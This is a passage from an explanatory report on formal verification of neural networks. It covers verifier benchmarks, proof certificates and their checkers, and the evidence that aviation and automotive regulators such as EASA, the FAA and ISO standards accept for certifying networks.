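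They then ran eight general-purpose verifiers for C programs, which take rounding into account. Each had 15 minutes of processor time per program. On average, the tools gave the right answer for 11% of the programs and a wrong one for 3%, and did not decide the rest. CBMC gave the most right answers, 371, but also 121 wrong ones. ESBMC, which Manino and colleagues help to develop, gave 162 right answers and no wrong ones. Most of the wrong answers were false alarms. Only PeSCo wrongly declared programs safe, and it did so ten times.

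The tools solved an average of 42% of the questions about single layers, but only 3% of those about whole controller networks with 64 to 256 neurons per layer, taken from an earlier VNN-COMP. Tools like these are therefore far from able to verify a driving network's software.

Translating the competition's networks into C also gave a rough idea of how often a change of program affects a verdict. Manino and colleagues reran the known counterexamples for 208 violated properties, and for two of those properties, none still worked. The competition's old tolerance rule may be partly responsible, since some of those inputs may never have been strict counterexamples.

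Known answers also helped the developers of these tools. An older version of ESBMC gave 295 wrong verdicts on the same programs, while the 2024 version gave none. The errors came from a faulty algorithm that nobody had noticed until an early version of the test set came out.

### Proof certificates

An engine can produce a certificate, a record of the reasoning behind its verdict. A separate program, called a proof checker, then checks each step. The checker can be much simpler than the engine because it does not have to find the proof.

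*Neural Network Verification with Proof Production* (Isac, Barrett and colleagues, 2022) added certificates to Marabou. Each certificate is a tree of cases, and each fork splits on whether a particular neuron is on or off. Each branch ends with evidence that it contains no counterexample, often a list of multipliers.

For the small network and the property "y is at most 2.5", a counterexample with both neurons on would have to meet four conditions:

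- y = h1 + h2
- h1 = x1 + x2
- h2 = x1 - x2
- y is more than 2.5

The certificate could give a multiplier of 1 for each of the three equations. The checker multiplies each equation by its multiplier and adds the results, which gives y = 2·x1. Since x1 is at most 1, y is at most 2, which contradicts the last condition. The checker does similar sums for the other three on/off combinations and confirms that the tree includes every combination.

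Farkas' lemma guarantees that suitable multipliers exist whenever a set of linear conditions has no solution. An engine may have to search for a long time to find a full set of cases and multipliers, but the checker only has to multiply, add and compare. Marabou can record the multipliers as it runs because the simplex method already works by combining equations.

On the ACAS Xu properties, Marabou produced certificates in almost all cases, which added an average of 5.7% to its running time. Checking a certificate was usually much faster than solving the original problem. The added time is small for a safety-critical network, but Marabou is no longer among the fastest engines. The 2022 method also covered only activation functions made of straight pieces, such as ReLU.

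Duong and colleagues, who develop NeuralSAT, argue that verifiers should supply evidence for their proofs. VNN-COMP does not yet require such evidence, but Ladner and colleagues name requiring it as a long-term goal. It would help settle disputes like the one over ACT's 200 proofs, because the organisers would not have to wait for someone to find a counterexample.

Certificates for hard problems could be very large. α,β-CROWN examined 1.1 billion cases in one proof about a drone controller. At only 100 bytes per case, a certificate that listed them all would take 110 GB. But the same result can have many proofs, and *Proof Minimization in Neural Network Verification* (2025) looks for smaller ones.

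Some engines save time by analysing a simplified network instead of the original. *Abstraction-Based Proof Production in Formal Verification of Neural Networks (Extended Abstract)* (2025) proposes a two-part certificate for this case. One part proves the property for the simplified network, and the other proves that the result also holds for the original. The researchers describe this work as preliminary.

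### What a certificate leaves unchecked

A certificate is only as reliable as the program that checks it. According to *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025), Marabou's built-in checker uses rounded arithmetic, so a rounding error could in principle make it accept a faulty certificate. Researchers have therefore also checked Marabou's certificates with a program written in Imandra, a language that supports exact calculations and lets developers prove that the checker is correct.

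Even a perfect checker would not guarantee that the program in the vehicle has the property that was proved. In the first example, y equals x in exact arithmetic, so an engine could produce a valid certificate that y is at least 0.5, but a 32-bit computer would still output 0. Checking a certificate also doesn't show whether the engineer chose the right property.

Mistakes can also happen before the proof begins, when the engine reads the network and the property from their files. The competition's old format for properties had no precise definition, and each team wrote its own program to read it, so engines differed slightly in what they accepted. If an engine misreads a limit of 0.5 as 0.05, it may produce a valid certificate for the wrong property. The 2026 format has a formal grammar and ready-made programs for reading it, which should make such errors rarer. A checker gives better protection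 if it reads the original files with its own code, because code shared with the engine could repeat the same mistake, as auto_LiRPA did in α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT.

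## What evidence do aviation and road regulators accept?

Aviation and road regulators accept tests, simulations, training records and structured safety arguments as evidence about neural networks. None appears to require a formal proof, but Europe's aviation regulator calls formal methods (mathematical proofs about software) a promising way to show that a network is robust.

### Why the usual avionics rules do not fit

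Developers of aircraft software normally follow a standard called DO-178C. They start with requirements such as "warn the pilot below 120 knots", break them into more detailed ones, and trace each line of code back to a requirement. They also measure structural coverage, the share of the code that their tests have run. If no test based on a requirement runs a line, that line may be a mistake.

A neural network passes these checks too easily. The program that runs an ACAS Xu network is mostly a loop of multiplications and additions, and every line traces to the requirement to calculate the next layer. But the network's advice depends on about 13,000 weights and biases, and no engineer can say which requirement a weight of 0.37 serves. Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, who work for aircraft and equipment makers, write in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* that every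 input exercises all the neurons to some degree. A single test can therefore reach 100% coverage.

Regulators and manufacturers are replacing these checks with "learning assurance", which covers the training data, the training process, the finished network and its conversion into onboard software. How much evidence a developer needs depends on how bad a failure could be, with levels running from A (catastrophic) through B (hazardous) and C (major) to D (minor).

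Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) will at first accept machine learning only in components below levels A and B. TCAS II, the collision avoidance system on today's airliners, is level B software, so a neural network doing the same job would probably not qualify, even if a verification engine had proved many properties about it.

### What EASA asks for

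EASA's March 2024 concept paper lists objectives and the evidence that EASA anticipates for each. The table shows the five objectives that matter most for verification engines.

| What the developer should show | Main evidence | Role of formal methods |
|---|---|---|
| The network meets its requirements | Tests based on the requirements | None named |
| Sensor noise does not upset it | Test cases across all operating conditions | None named |
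| It is robust in adverse conditions | Tests with fog, snow, unfamiliar inputs and adversarial inputs | "Promising", but limited to local evaluations |
| It will perform well on new data | Statistical bounds or a large test set | None named |
| Conversion to onboard software preserved its properties | Specific verification methods | Example of a method that EASA expects to be necessary |

The wording is strongest for the last objective, which is to show that the program on the aircraft still behaves like the trained network. This is awkward for current engines, because most of them analyse the network file in exact arithmetic and not the program itself. Tools that check the program exist, but they solved few of the problems in Manino and colleagues' tests. A developer may have an easier option, since EASA also mentions running the same test data through both the trained network and the program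 and comparing the results.

The objective about new data shows what kind of statement EASA wants besides robustness. It asks for a limit on the generalisation gap, the difference between a network's error rate in development and in use. One classic formula limits the gap to:

√((d · log(2N/d) + log(1/δ)) / N)

N is the number of training examples, d measures how complex the type of network is, and δ is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. With a million examples, d = 100,000 and δ = 0.05, the limit is 0.55, which is useless because the true error rate could be 55 percentage points higher than the measured one. EASA acknowledges that such limits are often too large for neural networks and suggests using a separate test set instead. With a million independent test examples, a standard formula gives a limit of about 0.1 percentage points. This limit applies to the average error over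 all operating conditions, whereas a robustness proof covers every input in one small region.

The concept paper is not binding, but EASA already applies its AI guidance to certification projects through special conditions. EASA is still developing formal rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025 in response to the EU's AI Act (EASA, 2026). According to AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, public comments closed in March 2026 and EASA had not responded to them as of September. A second proposal will adapt the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

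EASA also released a draft of its next concept paper in June 2026. The draft adds reinforcement learning and advanced automation, in which a person may supervise remotely or not at all (EASA, 2026). For now, developers choose their own methods. *Formulating a Learning Assurance Based Framework for AI Based Systems in Aviation* (2026) notes that no regulatory guidelines specify which tools to use for EASA's objectives.

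### The FAA and the joint standard

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) develops general rules from individual projects. Its 2024 roadmap recommends starting with less critical functions and with networks that stop learning before they enter service. The roadmap does not prescribe a verification method, so formal proof is allowed but neither required nor specifically recommended.

Developers and the FAA instead agree on suitable evidence for each project. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small network that Collins Aerospace, an aircraft equipment manufacturer, built to suggest cruising altitudes to pilots. The network is level D because the pilot decides whether to follow its suggestions. Collins described the network's design, operating conditions, training data and test results. The FAA then approved an "issue paper" that sets out how this evidence can satisfy the existing rules.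 The evidence that Bezzecchi and colleagues list includes no formal proof.

The FAA is also looking at other ways to organise the evidence. In a 2026 report for the agency, Paul, Prince and colleagues worked out an approach based on "overarching properties" and applied it to a system that lines an aircraft up with the runway. Under this approach, the developer has to show that they defined the right behaviour, that the system has it, and that nothing else in the system could cause unacceptable harm. A verification engine could help most with the second of these.

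Manufacturers would prefer a single standard that both regulators accept. A joint committee of the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE has been working on one since 2019. It is called ARP6983 in the US and ED-324 in Europe. EUROCAE's *WG-114* lists it as a draft, with a target publication date of 31 December 2026. The committee had earlier aimed for June.

SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a process for controlling data, training and verification but does not mention formal methods, so they seem to be optional there too. The first edition will cover only networks trained on labelled examples before they enter service, and only up to level C.

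The FAA worries that the draft concentrates on the development process instead of the finished product. The agency wants developers to measure properties such as the network's expected error and its sensitivity to small input changes. Proofs could fit this approach well because they are evidence about the finished network. For example, a proof can bound how much the output changes when an input changes, which is a measure of sensitivity.

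### ForMuLA, the fullest worked case

In 2023 EASA and Collins Aerospace finished ForMuLA, a project on using formal methods in learning assurance. EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA* describes the project's test case, a network that estimates how much longer a mechanical bearing in an aircraft will last. Maintenance staff use the estimate on the ground. An error would not immediately endanger a flight, but an estimate that is too high could leave a worn bearing in service.

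Collins turned the problem into the competition benchmark on remaining component life, which has three kinds of properties. Suppose the network estimates that a bearing will last another 200 hours:

- **Robustness:** If a few readings change by up to 40%, the estimate must stay close to 200, for example between 190 and 210.
- **Monotonicity:** If the readings show more wear, the estimate must not rise.
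- **If-then:** If the readings lie in a range typical of heavy wear, the estimate must lie in a matching range, for example below 50 hours.

The if-then properties are important because robustness and monotonicity are weak tests of accuracy. A network that output "200 hours" for every bearing would be perfectly robust and would never violate monotonicity, but it would fail the if-then property.

EASA concluded that formal methods can help assess stability, robustness and intended behaviour for several of its main certification objectives. The project also used statistical methods, including to check data quality. It did not prove that the estimates are accurate for real bearings, which depends on data about how bearings wear out. A robustness proof also covers only readings close to one recorded case. The benchmark's monotonicity questions are probably similarly limited, because the competition's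 file format could not compare two runs of a network until 2026.

EASA named scalability as the main unsolved problem and called for research on networks with many inputs. Ladner and colleagues report that seven engines settled all 62 questions in the 2026 competition. The networks tested had at most 800 inputs, so the problem now looks solved for networks of that size, but this is little help with camera images, which have many more inputs.

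The project's conclusions deserve some caution because Collins Aerospace had an interest in the outcome. Its slides listed "positioning Collins as a tech leader in the area" among the benefits (Collins Aerospace, 2023). But EASA took part in the project and used its results in later research, including a study with drone collision avoidance as one of its three test cases.

### When a proof can replace a test

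The regulator needs a reason to trust an engine before a developer can rely on its proof instead of a test. In aviation this is called tool qualification, and the main standard is DO-330. A tool needs qualification if developers rely on its output without checking it another way. EASA's 2026 overview applies the same principle to AI-based tools, which may not need qualification if someone independently verifies everything they produce.

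An engine cannot put an error into the aircraft's software, but it can miss one that is already there. For software at levels C and D, DO-330 gives such tools the lowest of five qualification levels. The developer has to:

1. State what the engine should do, including the types of layer and property it must handle.
2. Test that it does this on the computers and with the settings the project will use.
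3. Keep the version fixed and record any known faults.

This does not require inspecting the engine's source code, so a research program could in principle pass. The tests would need to be thorough. A test with overlapping windows would have exposed the bug that made α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT miscalculate average pooling layers, but somebody would have had to think of including one. Benchmarks with known answers, such as SoundnessBench, are a good source of tests. At levels A and B, the requirements are stricter if the developer also wants to use the proof to skip other kinds of checks.

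DO-333, a 2011 supplement to DO-178C, requires formal methods to be sound and developers to justify the methods' assumptions. SobolBox would fail the soundness requirement because it only samples inputs. An engine that assumes exact arithmetic would need a separate argument that rounding cannot change the result.

Regulators have accepted proofs for ordinary software under certain conditions. Airbus, for example, used a proof tool called Caveat in place of some tests of small pieces of A380 software. No developer appears to have announced that it has qualified a neural network verification engine for a certified aircraft function. Proof certificates could make qualification easier, because the developer could qualify a small program that checks the proofs instead of the whole engine.

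### Standards for cars

Road standards rely heavily on the safety case, a structured, evidence-based argument that a vehicle is safe enough for a particular use. Three standards are especially relevant to driving networks. None requires formal verification, but a developer can include a proof as evidence under any of them.

| Standard | What it covers |
|---|---|
| ISO 21448 (2022) | Hazards that arise without any fault, for example when glare blinds a camera |
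| ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) | Safety of AI in vehicles, from training data to monitoring after release |
| UL 4600 (first edition 2020) | What a safety case for a self-driving vehicle should contain |

Another standard, ISO/IEC 24029-2, explains how to use formal methods to assess a neural network's robustness. It applies to all industries, and a car company could cite it to justify the method it used in a proof.

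ISO 21448 divides driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether the developer knows about them, and it aims to shrink the group of unknown hazards. A verification engine could help by finding unknown failures within a situation that someone has already described, such as a small change to an image of a stop sign that makes the network miss the sign. It cannot identify situations the developer has overlooked, such as flooded roads.

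These standards are voluntary unless a regulator or customer insists on them. Approval rules vary by country. UN Regulation 157, which many countries in Europe and Asia apply, covers automated lane keeping on motorways. An approval authority or its technical service audits the manufacturer's safety documents and tests the car on a track and on public roads. The EU's 2022 rules for fully automated vehicles use a similar mix of audits and tests, and also accept simulations if the manufacturer shows that the simulations match reality. Neither set of rules requires a proof about a neural network.

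In the United States, manufacturers certify that their own cars meet federal safety standards, which do not test how well the software drives. The national regulator can investigate and order a recall afterwards. Some states add their own requirements. California, for example, issues separate permits for testing self-driving cars and for offering them to the public.

### What operators submit

Self-driving companies rely mainly on simulation, track tests, road data and safety cases. Waymo published its approach to safety cases in 2023. Aurora, which develops self-driving trucks, said it had completed a safety case before starting driverless deliveries in Texas in 2025. Neither company's published argument depends on a proof about its driving network.

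Simulation lets a company test dangerous situations without putting anyone at risk. In 2021 Waymo reported simulations of 72 fatal crashes in and around Chandler, Arizona. Its software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who started it, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The result is encouraging, but Waymo ran the study itself, and simulating a past crash does not test whether the cameras would have detected the other car in the light that day.

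Road miles avoid that problem but accumulate slowly. The US has roughly 1.1 road deaths per 100 million miles. A company would need to drive about 270 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its self-driving cars have a lower rate. Waymo has driven about that far, but over many versions of its software, and it is unclear how much the older miles still count after a network changes. Less severe crashes are more common, so companies can compare those rates much sooner.

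### The case for proof and the case against

The best argument for formal proof is that testing cannot show that catastrophic failures are rare enough. Aviation rules require them to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing alone would take about 3 billion hours without a failure, or more than 300,000 years for one aircraft. Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance systems, made a similar argument about cars in 2017 and proposed mathematical rules for safe driving decisions. Those rules apply to planning and assume that the car has perceived its surroundings correctly, so following them does not prove that the camera network is correct.

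Researchers at Airbus are among the main supporters of proofs about networks themselves. Ducoffe and Povéda (2024) write that aviation guidance is "advocating for" formal methods, which is rather stronger than EASA's own wording. In *Certification of avionic software based on machine learning*, Ducoffe, Gabreau and colleagues (2024) studied a network that estimates an aircraft's braking distance, where worse brakes should never lead to a shorter estimate. Their method uses a mixed-integer solver to put an upper limit on how much of the input range could break this rule, which a test set would not provide.

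The argument that proofs add little at present is based on their narrow coverage. EASA cautions that they seem limited to local evaluations, and the FAA's list of measurements mostly concerns the size of a network's errors in normal use. Philip Koopman, who led the drafting of UL 4600, has long emphasised situations that developers failed to foresee. A proof cannot cover those, because someone has to specify its input range in advance.

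Proofs would be most valuable at levels A and B, where the argument about rare failures is strongest, but EASA's initial approach and the first edition of the joint standard both exclude networks from those levels. At level C, the usual target is about one failure in 100,000 flight hours. Demonstrating that takes around 300,000 hours without a failure, which a thousand simulators could complete in less than two weeks. If the simulators are realistic enough, a manufacturer has little reason to qualify a verification engine as well.
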